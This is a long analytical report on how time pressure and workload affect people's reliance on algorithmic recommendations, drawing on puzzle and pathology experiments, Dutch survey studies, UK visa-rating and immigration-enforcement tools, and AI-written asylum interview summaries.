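When the advice appeared with the puzzle, the timers raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. When the advice appeared after people had given a first answer, the increase was 8 points and the evidence for it was weak. This fairly directly supports the claim that people follow a machine's mistakes more when they have less time. The 18 points probably overstate the advice's influence, though. People working alone also made more mistakes when hurried, so some of those who matched a poor recommendation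 might have chosen the same medicine anyway. Half of the poor recommendations were medicines that worked, so accepting one of those was only a mild error.

The study did not report how often participants followed correct advice. But the group that saw the advice with the puzzle probably followed correct advice more often, since its accuracy fell by only 3 points even though its members copied much more incorrect advice. Relying on the advice was sensible for someone in a hurry, because people working alone under the timers scored only 51%.

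The hurried participants also finished puzzles faster. At the average speeds in the table, a person who saw advice with each puzzle would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without the timers and 29 with them. Their total score would rise from about 12 points to 22, but they would also copy about seven poor recommendations, up from fewer than three.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 participants, found no clear increase in over-reliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When advice was shown with the puzzle, over-reliance was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason for the small difference is that people kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. The researchers therefore kept the two conditions apart in the larger experiment.

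Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, gave participants spatial reasoning and counting tasks and always asked for a first answer before showing the AI's suggestion. They separately varied the time allowed for the first answer and for weighing the suggestion. The effect of limiting the time for the first answer depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision, though they tended to stick with their first answers. The finding about following the AI concerns its suggestions in general, and people who ignore them avoid its errors but also miss its corrections.

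### Pathologists with limited time

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In both rounds, they had limited time for half of the images. The AI was a working image-recognition model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

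The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert whose unaided estimate had been correct switched to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it left the estimates further from the truth. For example, if an expert correctly puts a sample at 20% and the AI says 40%, moving to 28% or to 38% counts as one reversal either way, but 38% is a much larger error.

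If every expert judged every image, 7% amounts to about 39 reversals, or roughly 20 with limited time and 20 without. With so few reversals, a moderate change in their frequency could easily go undetected. Some reversals may also have been unrelated to the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, do not always give the same answer. No group repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens.

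The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate. The AI's weight increased when time was short but remained slightly below that of the expert's own estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

According to Rosbach and colleagues, a study by Rastogi and colleagues also found that people with less time stayed closer to the AI's answer when predicting students' performance. Rosbach and colleagues add that the wider research is mixed and that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

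### Why hurried people copy advice or ignore it

One explanation is that people without time to work out an answer accept the tool's answer without checking it, so the effect on accuracy depends on how good the tool is. This is consistent with the results for the puzzle-solvers who saw the advice first, and for the pathologists, who relied on the AI more when hurried and made larger errors when its advice was misleading.

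A more hopeful possibility is that advice frees time for hard cases. Reviewers could accept the easy recommendations quickly and spend the time saved on the doubtful ones, so they might catch as many errors as before, or more. The puzzle experiment offers some support for this: even under the timers, participants who were less inclined to copy poor advice did better than both people working alone and the AI by itself. Their advantage is partly a result of how Swaroop and colleagues sorted participants, because they grouped them by how often they copied poor advice, and copying it leads to errors. But the pattern mostly held when they sorted people by the first ten minutes and measured accuracy in the last ten.

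People do not necessarily spend saved time where the errors are. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades, but also when they chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Someone who chooses easy answers may finish satisfied and still miss the worst mistakes. These were workshops for designing better software, and everyone had the same time limit, so they do not show how the participants would have worked with more time.

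Hurried people may also ignore advice because using it takes time. Cao and colleagues found that a shorter final stage reduced reliance, which fits this explanation. The luggage experiment with early advice may fit too, because performance fell when people had less time, even with the better aid. That aid was highly reliable, so following it more closely should have protected them from the effects of having less time. Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage research as a case in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

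Many of these results make sense if hurried people choose whatever requires the least further work. That would mean accepting advice that is there from the start, but keeping an answer they have already given. Patent examiners and appeal judges likewise moved towards the decision that took less work to justify. The luggage experiment with late advice is harder to explain this way, because the advice did protect hurried people. Perhaps a verdict on a bag is so quick to read that even they could use it.

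None of these experiments tested that explanation directly. If it is right, the timing of advice matters a great deal in public offices, where a risk score or draft decision is usually in the file before the official has formed a view. The puzzle-solvers copied more errors when they received advice at that stage.

### Dutch officials and a teacher's score

Researchers studying public-sector decisions have instead tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human adviser. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three teachers would not have their contract renewed. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The survey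 described the scores as 95% accurate and attributed them either to an algorithm or to human consultants.

The scores and the evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a positive or mixed evaluation, while one of the others had a negative evaluation. The table shows how many participants followed the scores and chose the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants |
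|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated the two sources alike, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Most people in every group chose the teacher with the worst written evaluation. These results count against the idea that officials are particularly submissive to computers, but they do not show that algorithms have no influence, because every group saw a score and the experiments could not measure its effect. By contrast, *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) compared people who had an aid for detecting aircraft conflicts with people who had none. Those with the aid were more accurate when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

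The second and third Dutch experiments also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits what one already believes about a person or group. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typically Dutch one. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% against the teacher with the Dutch name. The evidence for this difference is modest. It was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned because they predicted the direction, and it was no longer significant when they excluded participants who had not read the task properly. They found no sign that selective adherence was stronger for algorithmic advice than for human advice.

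Civil servants, by contrast, followed the score against 5.0% of the teachers with a Moroccan name and 8.3% of those with a Dutch name. The survey took place shortly after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities had wrongly accused many families of fraud. An algorithm had helped select the families for scrutiny, partly by nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. About a third of the participants mentioned it when asked about algorithms in government. Those who did not know that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly warier of the algorithm than of the consultants. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought respectable, particularly as the survey panel had links to the government.

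None of the three experiments varied caseload or review time. They also made the score unusually easy to question, because the contrary evidence appeared beside it in a few words. The Dutch results therefore show how people respond when they can see that the evidence conflicts with the score, but an official with no time to open the file may not see the conflict.

It is also unclear whether haste would worsen selective adherence. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which time pressure strengthened several biases, including racial ones. But Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found that pathologists gave an AI's estimate more weight when it agreed with their own mistaken one, and that time pressure seemed to weaken this tendency. The study has the same design and number of experts as *Stuck on Suggestions*, so it is probably another analysis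 of the same experiment. Favouring one's own estimate of a tissue sample is also very different from stereotyping a group of people.

### What it costs to think first

Several designs are meant to stop people from accepting advice too readily. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical care, describes systems that delay the recommendation or ask for a provisional decision before showing it. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing* strategies. People who have to commit to an answer must look at the evidence, and can then notice when the machine's advice differs from their own. If the advice is visible from the start, they may never form a separate view to compare with it.

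In the larger puzzle experiment, over-reliance under the timers was lower when people answered before seeing the advice (44%) than when they saw it with the puzzle (59%). But answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, which adds 23 minutes over 100 puzzles. Forty of those puzzles would have a poor recommendation, and people who answered first would accept about six fewer of these, so avoiding each one would take nearly four extra minutes.

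With a better tool, preventing each bad acceptance would take much more review time. If only five recommendations in 100 were poor and everything else stayed the same, the same 23 extra minutes would prevent fewer than one bad acceptance on average, or about one per half hour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the mistake would harm the person affected. Half an hour is justified to prevent a wrongful deportation, but not a small error in a parking refund.

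Answering first barely improved overall accuracy (76% compared with 74%). One possible reason is that people who have put effort into their own answer also dismiss correct advice, a risk that Swaroop and colleagues mention in connection with experts.

Delaying the advice until participants had answered helped most on hard puzzles, among those who tended to copy poor advice. Under the timers, it raised their accuracy on these puzzles from 55% to 70%. On easy puzzles it only slowed them down. Participants who copied less had similar accuracy with both arrangements, and on hard puzzles they were faster when the advice came first. An agency could therefore save time by asking reviewers for a provisional view only in difficult cases, if it can identify them. The software's own estimate of its uncertainty might help, but it would miss errors the software makes when that estimate is low.

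Taking longer is not always a sign of better judgement. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) recorded how long people took to make diagnoses with an AI's help. In the low-stakes group, longer decisions were associated with higher odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice, but also with lower odds of accepting right advice. The link between time and resisting wrong advice almost disappeared in the higher-stakes group. The participants chose how long to take, so the extra time may not have made them more independent of the AI, as people who disagree with a machine may simply need longer to decide.

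An office that asks staff for a provisional decision without giving them more time may gain nothing. Rushed staff could enter a token answer and then copy the recommendation, or they could stick with a hasty answer even when the recommendation is right.

### How much carries over to an office

The puzzle experiment paid participants $7 and offered a $3 bonus to the best performer in each group. Nobody's benefits or right to stay in a country depended on the answer. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could score every response immediately. In an office, a wrong decision may come to light only after an appeal, or never. Reviewers who do not hear about their mistakes have little chance to learn when the tool is unreliable.

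Time pressure could also have a stronger effect in an office for other reasons. The timers carried no penalty, while an official who misses an output target may have to explain it to a manager. Participants could forget the puzzles they had not reached, but an official's unfinished cases remain the next day. Everything needed to check a recommendation fitted on one screen, whereas a benefit claim or an asylum file can run to many documents, so an official would save more time by accepting the recommendation without a proper check.

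But officials also have advantages that the online participants lacked. They know the field, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. They may be able to ask a colleague or set a difficult case aside. They are responsible for the result, which may make them more careful, although they may care more about the mistakes that managers notice than about those that do the most harm. The experiments therefore give better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. A tighter target in a benefits office would not necessarily raise over-reliance by 18 points.

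Errors were also unusually common in the experiments. Forty per cent of the recommendations for the aliens were wrong or second-best, so participants had good reason to keep checking. An official using a tool that is wrong in two cases out of 100 may see dozens of sound recommendations before a bad one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that repeated experience with reliable systems could make officials more deferential than their participants were. A survey with a single decision cannot test this, which is one reason evidence from real workplaces, such as child-protection hotlines, is valuable.

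Participants who had hurried under the timers kept hurrying after the timers were gone, which may be the most worrying result for managers. If officials do the same, a temporary backlog could reduce checking long after the office has cleared it. This is speculative, since the experiment lasted only 20 minutes, but an office could test it by rechecking samples of cases from before, during and after a busy period.

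## British visa and removal tools: when disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

In the alien-medicine experiment, a participant who distrusted the advice could choose a different medicine. An official who disagrees with software may have to write an explanation, copy documents and get a manager's approval, while one who agrees can move on to the next case. The extra work gives officials a reason to agree when they are short of time.

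The British Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has used two tools that raise this problem. One rated visa applications by risk, and the other recommends actions for immigration enforcement staff to consider.

### A rating that set the time per case

UK Visas and Immigration, the Home Office's visa directorate, handled about 2.9 million applications in the year to March 2016, more than three-quarters of them for visits. In 2015 it began introducing a *streaming tool*, which used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate each application green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk, with a greater likelihood of refusal). The ratings drew on records of immigration abuse, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. An officer then decided whether to grant or refuse the visa.

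*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the then Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, covers two of the offices that made these decisions. Managers told inspectors how many decisions a fully trained officer should complete in a shift. The table converts their benchmarks for visit visas into minutes per case, assuming 420 minutes of work a day.

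| Rating | Croydon, decisions per day | Croydon, minutes each | Istanbul, decisions per day | Istanbul, minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super green | – | – | 100 | 4.2 |
| Green | 75 | 5.6 | 70 | 6.0 |
| Amber | 35 | 12.0 | 35 | 12.0 |
| Red | 25 | 16.8 | 30 | 14.0 |

In Istanbul, the "super green" rating went to applicants whose low risk was well documented, for example by earlier trips to Britain. These cases needed little or no judgement, so junior staff could decide them.

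A Croydon officer had three times as long for a red application as for a green one. This is sensible if the ratings are right, but when the tool wrongly rated a case green, the officer had only a third as long to notice the mistake as a red rating would have allowed. Red and amber cases also got extra checks, known as *enrichment*, in which staff might verify documents, telephone an employer or interview a sponsor in Britain. A single question in the tool could determine how closely staff looked at an application. Croydon staff recalled that when somebody temporarily deleted one question, some applications that would have been green came out amber and created extra work.

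Officers in Istanbul often worked faster than the benchmarks. They averaged about 90 visit decisions a day in each of the summer months of 2016 and 117 in October. The average peaked at 137 that autumn, when more people applied for family visits. That rate left just over three minutes per decision and exceeded even the benchmark for super-green cases.

Senior managers told the inspectors that they had borrowed some decision makers from elsewhere and that staff may have worked slightly longer days. Three minutes may therefore be an underestimate, especially if the office counted the borrowed officers' decisions but not their working days. The inspectors could not say with confidence whether the benchmarks were appropriate. But they thought three minutes left even an experienced officer little time to consider the evidence, particularly in amber and red cases.

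### What each decision required

Under Home Office guidance, the amount of paperwork depended on the rating and the decision. Managers also had to check some decisions before applicants received them. The table shows the requirements for green and red applications.

| Rating | Decision | Written reasons | Documents to keep | Manager's check because of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Grant | Note on file | None | No |
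| Green | Refuse | Letter to the applicant | Relevant copies | Yes |
| Red | Grant | Note on file | Relevant copies | Yes |
| Red | Refuse | Letter to the applicant | Relevant copies | No |

An officer who agreed with a green rating only had to write a note to grant the visa, while one who disagreed had to write a reasoned refusal letter, make photocopies and take up a manager's time. The effort was more even for red applications, where an officer who agreed still had to write a refusal letter and one who disagreed needed a manager's approval. The tool therefore made agreeing easiest for green applications, which officers had the least time to review.

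The benchmarks did not include time for photocopying. Locally recruited assistants could help with it in Istanbul, but Croydon officers had to do it themselves. The inspectors found 47 Croydon cases in their samples with no documents on file, compared with 14 from Istanbul. Croydon managers blamed the lack of time for copying. If they were right, some officers saved time by leaving documents off the file rather than by changing their decisions, so making disagreement more work does not always produce agreement.

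Officers sometimes granted visas with little written explanation. Inspectors sampled 40 granted visit visas from Croydon and 40 from Istanbul, and found incomplete or generic notes in 25 of the Croydon cases and none of the Istanbul ones. Croydon staff said they were following local instructions to paste in a standard text. UK Visas and Immigration denied that this local guidance existed, but said that in low-risk cases an officer needed only to confirm that the evidence supported the application.

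One Croydon officer used the standard text in an amber case, in which a man with temporary residence in Morocco wanted to spend three months with his British wife. She was supposed to pay for everything, but she had just over £400 in the bank and a daughter to support. The officer's note said that staff had completed extra checks. When the inspectors asked what those were, UK Visas and Immigration admitted that nobody had done them. The man stayed for 30 days, so the visa may have done no harm, but anyone who read the file would have thought the officer had checked more than they had.

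### Few green refusals, many red grants

Croydon supplied figures for visit visas in January and February 2017. The numbers of grants and refusals below are calculated from its percentages.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 13,066 (96.4%) | 494 (3.6%) |
| Amber | 3,662 | 2,969 (81.1%) | 693 (18.9%) |
| Red | 6,421 | 3,120 (48.6%) | 3,301 (51.4%) |

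Officers granted nearly half of the red applications, which is good evidence that they did not merely copy the tool's rating. However, they had more time for these cases, and often more information. A red rating was also a weaker recommendation than it sounds. It indicated a greater likelihood of refusal, and it may be reasonable to rate many honest applicants red so that somebody looks at them closely.

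The green figures are harder to interpret because nobody independently re-decided a sample of those cases. Assuming all 494 refusals were correct, officers caught 91% of the tool's mistakes in that stream if 4% of green applications deserved refusal, but only 36% if 10% did. It is impossible to tell from Croydon's records which rate is closer to the truth.

The table also cannot show whether having less time made officers follow the tool more. Green cases differed from red ones in actual risk as well as in the minutes allowed, and low-risk applicants should be approved more often however long officers spend on each case.

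Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, which he described as an unconscious reluctance to look for, or properly weigh, evidence against the rating. He thought demanding output targets might make this worse. Some staff told the inspectors that the rating was usually correct but only a guide, and managers in both offices called the tool a work in progress. Yet managers appeared to use the rating to defend certain decisions that the inspectors disputed. In one case, from Istanbul or Croydon, the officer had recorded a sponsor's immigration status wrongly. The Home Office conceded the error but maintained that the decision was correct, and mentioned that the tool had rated the application low risk.

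### Managers checked the disagreements

A manager had to check every refusal of a green-rated application and every grant of a red-rated one before the decision went out. To grant a red-rated application, the officer needed the manager's approval, which could be oral, and the manager had to record a justification. Agreeing with the rating did not in itself require a manager's check. Other warning signs, such as a bad immigration record or suspected deception, also triggered a check, so managers will have seen some red refusals. Granted green applications, which made up more than half of Croydon's visit cases, did not need the mandatory check.

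One argument for this arrangement is that an officer who grants a visa to a high-risk applicant may be careless, inexperienced or even corrupt, and a second opinion protects against that. Another is that managers can't read everything, and the cases where an officer and a tool disagree are likely to contain more mistakes than the rest. The inspectors found that managers had usually carried out the mandatory checks in the sampled files. The inspectors thought these checks helped to prevent errors in cases that staff had recognised as higher risk.

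The workload was heavy, however. Croydon had over 3,600 green refusals and red grants in January and February 2017, and five managers instead of the agreed eight. Over 41 working days, each manager had to check an average of 17 to 18 of these decisions a day, which allowed about 24 minutes for each if the manager did nothing else. Managers also had to check other kinds of decisions, keep applications moving, and supervise staff, and the inspectors found that much of this work was not getting done.

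Many of the checks appeared superficial. Managers mostly recorded them with standard text, and in eight cases they approved particularly poor record-keeping. But a thorough check could catch errors. In one settlement case, a Croydon officer wrote that there was no evidence a married couple had ever met. The manager read the applicant's earlier applications, found that the applicant had visited the British partner several times since 2011, and made the officer rewrite the refusal.

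Checking only disagreements also distorts an office's picture of where its mistakes are. Suppose 30 of 1,000 green applications deserve refusal, and officers refuse 20, 15 of them correctly. A manager who caught every wrong refusal would overturn the other five, but the 15 wrongly granted visas would go undiscovered because nobody checks the 980 grants. Every mistake the manager found would be a case where an officer had disagreed with the tool. An office relying on those findings would conclude that disagreeing was risky and agreeing was safe, although agreement had produced three times as many errors.

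Croydon's managers could not have checked every green grant in those two months, because each would have had to read 64 more files a day. A random 5% sample would have added about three a day. Checking a sample that small stops few individual mistakes, but it lets an office estimate how many there are.

The rules did provide for managers to check random samples of selected kinds of work after applicants had received their decisions. Because the rules set no number, these samples were the easiest work to drop. Croydon's managers told the inspectors they had been unable to do any. The shortage of managers therefore removed the one routine check that might have found a wrongly granted green application.

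Officers had little chance to learn from their mistakes either. Managers often corrected small errors themselves without telling the officer responsible. One officer told the inspectors, "I've never had any feedback, so I assume that all my decisions are correct". In January 2017, managers in Istanbul began sending errors back to the officer who had made them.

Poor record-keeping also made later checks difficult. In 81 of 409 sampled cases, the inspectors could not tell from the documents on file whether the decision had been reasonable. Refusals required extra work, but the inspectors still disputed 11 of the 49 Croydon refusals they sampled during their visit and 5 of 50 in Istanbul.

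One of the refused applicants was a delivery driver living in Israel, whose employer was taking 700 employees and family members to Britain as a bonus. The officer said there was no evidence that the company could pay. Visa staff had already contacted the company, which confirmed the details, and an internet search would have shown that it could afford the trip. UK Visas and Immigration reversed the refusal, but by then the driver had missed the trip. The inspectors did not publish the colour ratings for the disputed refusals, so it is unclear whether the ratings contributed to them.

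### The 2020 inspection and the end of the tool

Bolt's 2017 report recommended that the Home Office change its quality checks to deal with possible confirmation bias in green applications that were granted. UK Visas and Immigration strongly rejected his concern that the tool might in effect be making decisions.

Bolt's inspectors looked at the tool again in 2018 and 2019, when the Home Office was using a third version. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, was satisfied that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. Officers assessed the cases individually, tested the evidence where necessary and were comfortable recommending grants. Managers still had to validate decisions that departed from the rating.

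Bolt was less sure about green applications. Croydon staff said that 99.5% of them now succeeded. At that rate, officers would have refused only about 68 of the 13,560 green applications in the 2017 figures, instead of 494. The tool may have become better at picking out low-risk applicants, or officers may have been looking less carefully. Bolt doubted that officers were considering every green case on its merits, given the daily output expectations, the very high grant rate and the limited capacity for quality checks.

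UK Visas and Immigration had not systematically compared the quality of decisions before and after it moved work from overseas offices to Britain. It also could not show that it had examined warning signs, including a rise in the number of decisions overturned on administrative review, the internal process for reconsidering them. Even a careful study of those reviews would have revealed little about whether applications rated green were wrongly granted, because people who are wrongly given a visa do not ask the Home Office to reconsider.

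The tool's own data were also unlikely to reveal the effects of a wrong rating. Those data included breaches of visa conditions by people who had entered Britain, but an applicant whom an officer wrongly refused had no chance to show that they would have obeyed the conditions. A red rating that contributed to a wrongful refusal could therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

The tool ended because of a dispute about discrimination rather than time. The Home Office agreed in 2020 to withdraw it under threat of litigation because it discriminated between certain nationalities, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, an article by the campaign group Privacy International. Inspectors examined its replacement in 2022–23. Removing an unfair criterion does not by itself give officers more time or change which decisions managers check, so a redesigned tool can be fairer to applicants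 while its remaining mistakes are still hard to catch.

### When is it worth disagreeing?

A simple model shows how extra work can affect an official who has already read the file and has doubts. Let *p* be the official's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Correcting an error is worth *V* to the official, and overturning a sound recommendation does equal damage. Disagreement also costs *C* more than agreement, in additional minutes, explanation and scrutiny. The official overrides the recommendation if

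*pV* − (1 − *p*)*V* > *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > ½ + *C*/(2*V*).

If agreeing and disagreeing take equal effort, *C* is zero and the official chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. If disagreeing takes more effort, the official needs to be more than 50% sure that the tool is wrong before disagreeing, and when *C* is as large as *V*, no amount of certainty is enough.

Suppose an official would spend up to 60 minutes to correct an error, and disagreeing with a recommendation adds the equivalent of 12 minutes. The official then overrides a recommendation when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 60%. On a busy day, the queue makes each minute matter twice as much, so the same official would spend only 30 minutes to correct an error, and the threshold rises to 70%. An official who is 65% sure that a rating is wrong would therefore override it on the quiet day but accept it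 on the busy one, despite reading the file just as carefully.

When disagreeing takes work, the official can also be discouraged from reading the file at all. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, how suspicious the official must be before examining a draft depends on the benefit of finding an error, which is smaller if correcting the error takes work. If the error would cause a loss equivalent to 60 minutes and takes 12 minutes to correct, the net benefit is 48 minutes, so the threshold of suspicion rises by a quarter, for example from 16% to 20%. Some errors then get through because nobody looked for them, and others because someone noticed them but didn't think objecting was worth the work.

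Nobody has measured these quantities for visa officers, and real officers weigh things the model leaves out. An officer may fear blame for a visitor who overstays more than blame for refusing an honest one, which would make a green rating easier to override and a red one harder. Scrutiny can also improve decisions if it makes officers prepare better reasons. But the model explains why the total amount of paperwork matters less than the difference between the two choices. Requiring a short explanation either way would slow everyone down, but it would not give anyone a reason to prefer agreement.

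### Recommendations for immigration enforcement

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to find cases for immigration-enforcement staff. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes the ministry's explanation of how it works. A *business rule* selects records that meet certain conditions and recommends the next action for staff to consider. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool lists the results in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts the recommendation if it is appropriate or rejects it if not.

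Privacy International obtained redacted manuals and training guides after a year of freedom of information requests. By its reading, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and a rejected recommendation stays open to change for longer than an accepted one. The group argues that officials with heavy targets and backlogs will be tempted to approve recommendations without much thought.

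The explanation is the clearer of these two problems. Like a visa officer's refusal letter, it makes disagreeing more work, although a short explanation would add much less. It may also be useful, because the people who maintain the rules need to know why staff reject their results. Acceptances don't give them this information, so they could discover that a rule is too broad only if officials take the trouble to object.

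Officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, which could encourage either choice. A cautious official might prefer to reject a recommendation because there is more time to correct a mistake. But a rejection may feel unfinished because others can reopen it, while an acceptance settles the matter sooner. The shorter period for changing an acceptance disadvantages the person concerned if an official accepts a recommendation hastily and reconsiders after the tool no longer allows a change.

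The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject a recommendation when the action is inappropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems.

This last point complicates the campaigners' argument. If the same official has to enter the action, accepting may take more work than rejecting. Suppose explaining a rejection takes three minutes and entering an accepted action takes five. Rejecting would then save the official two minutes. But if a colleague makes the entry, rejecting would take the first official three minutes longer than accepting. The second step also gives staff another chance to notice a mistake, but only if they check the case again. If each official assumes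 that the other has checked it, the second step may add no protection.

The statement about targets leaves open whether managers expect staff to deal with a certain number of cases a day. An office can have that expectation without a target for the share of recommendations that staff accept. The time available for each case would then affect how carefully staff check, even if managers had no preference for acceptance. Privacy International refers to punishing targets, but its article gives no figures for the output managers expect from IPIC users.

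### What IPIC influences

The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about how much the recommendations matter. The ministry says IPIC helps decide which case a caseworker should deal with next. It says the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that staff do not use it to decide on removal directions or bail conditions. Privacy International found that the training materials refer to EU Settlement Scheme cases (for EU citizens living in Britain), immigration bail conditions, and returns (removals from the country).

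These accounts may be compatible. A recommendation to review someone's bail conditions leaves open what those conditions should be, but choosing whose case to consider can still have serious consequences. A person whose name comes up early may face enforcement action that someone in a similar position avoids for months. A low place in the list could also prolong the wait for someone who needs a decision that would help them.

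Officials can reject an unsuitable recommendation, but even if they consider every recommendation carefully, they have no obvious way to notice a case that the rules have left out. An incomplete patent search can produce similar errors of omission.

Errors in the underlying records are also hard to catch. Privacy International says the Home Office has listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If a rule selects someone because of a wrong entry, and the official checks the recommendation against the same entry, the recommendation will appear correct. To find the mistake, the official would need to consult another document or contact the person, which takes longer than reading the file.

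On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint about IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool with the Information Commissioner, the British data-protection regulator, according to its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. Computer Weekly reported that the legal submission ran to 94 pages and that the Home Office could face a ban on using the algorithms unlawfully. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International says the tools appear to assist or even replace human decision-making without sufficient safeguards.

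The Commissioner had accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC in November 2024, including its statement that the tool only makes recommendations. But that was a freedom of information case about whether the ministry could withhold parts of the documents because people might use them to evade immigration controls. The Commissioner decided that it could. He did not have to decide whether officials gave each recommendation enough thought to satisfy data-protection law.

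The manuals also don't show how often staff catch IPIC's errors, because they describe what staff are supposed to do. The Home Office has not published that rate. It says it tests all its data and business rules once a year by taking a random sample from a rule or feature. These tests could reveal a faulty rule, but not whether staff notice the faults.

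## British asylum decisions: productivity targets and AI-written summaries

British asylum staff have had AI-written summaries of interviews since April 2026, along with a tool that searches the Home Office's country guidance. An official who reads a summary cannot see what it leaves out, whereas a visa officer who doubted a colour rating could at least see what the software had concluded. In 2025, managers in the asylum service raised output targets while the quality of decisions was well below the official standard.

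### From interview to decision

An asylum applicant has a screening interview and later a *substantive interview*, in which they explain in detail why they need protection. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. An official studies it alongside the Home Office's policy notes on the applicant's country and writes a decision. Refused applicants can normally appeal to a tribunal.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026, sets out the two questions the official has to decide. The first is whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would cause them to fear persecution, and does fear it. The second is whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if they return. The immigration rules require the official to consider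 all the relevant facts about the applicant and the country, so one overlooked answer in a long interview can matter a great deal.

Sometimes one official conducts the asylum interview and another writes the decision. In a 2025 survey, 73% of decision makers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which one official does both. An official who has just interviewed someone may notice that a summary omits an important answer, but a colleague who takes over the file must rely on the documents alone.

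### Higher output targets and poor quality scores

The survey was part of an inspection that David Bolt began in June 2025 and his successor as chief inspector finished. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that the Home Office raised productivity targets for decision makers in July 2025 and that a time-and-motion study later supported the increase. None of the core decision-making units was meeting its quality target at the time, and the Home Office put no more emphasis on quality than before. Tuckett does not say how many cases the new targets required, so they cannot be converted into minutes per case.

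The Home Office wanted to reduce the number of people waiting for a decision and stop housing them in hotels. The number of undecided cases fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to below 50,000 in November 2025. Applicants also benefit from quicker decisions, provided the decisions are correct.

The Home Office grades a sample of decisions from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 are satisfactory and allow only minor errors. Grade 3 means at least one significant error. A decision with a more serious "fail" error gets grade 4 if the outcome is probably right and 5 if it is probably wrong. Grade 5 also covers fail errors on matters such as safeguarding and modern slavery. The target is for 75% of decisions to get grade 1 or 2. The table gives the inspectors' count.

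| Period | Decisions sampled | Grades 1–2 | Grades 3–4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

For the most recent period, the Home Office's own analysis gave 62% instead of 54%. The inspectors could not reconcile the two figures, but both are well below 75%.

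EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* says that quality declined significantly as the backlog fell. That is true compared with July 2019 to December 2020, when the service met the 75% target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. But the table shows a modest improvement since 2023. The table cannot show the effect of the July 2025 increase, because only the last four months of the final period came after it.

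The Home Office has also proposed relabelling decisions graded 3 and 4 as "correct decisions with errors" in its published results. By the inspectors' figures, an office where 54% of decisions were satisfactory could then report that 94% were correct. A poor assessment can still lead to the right outcome, but many poor assessments may mean that staff are not reading or reasoning carefully enough to get the next case right.

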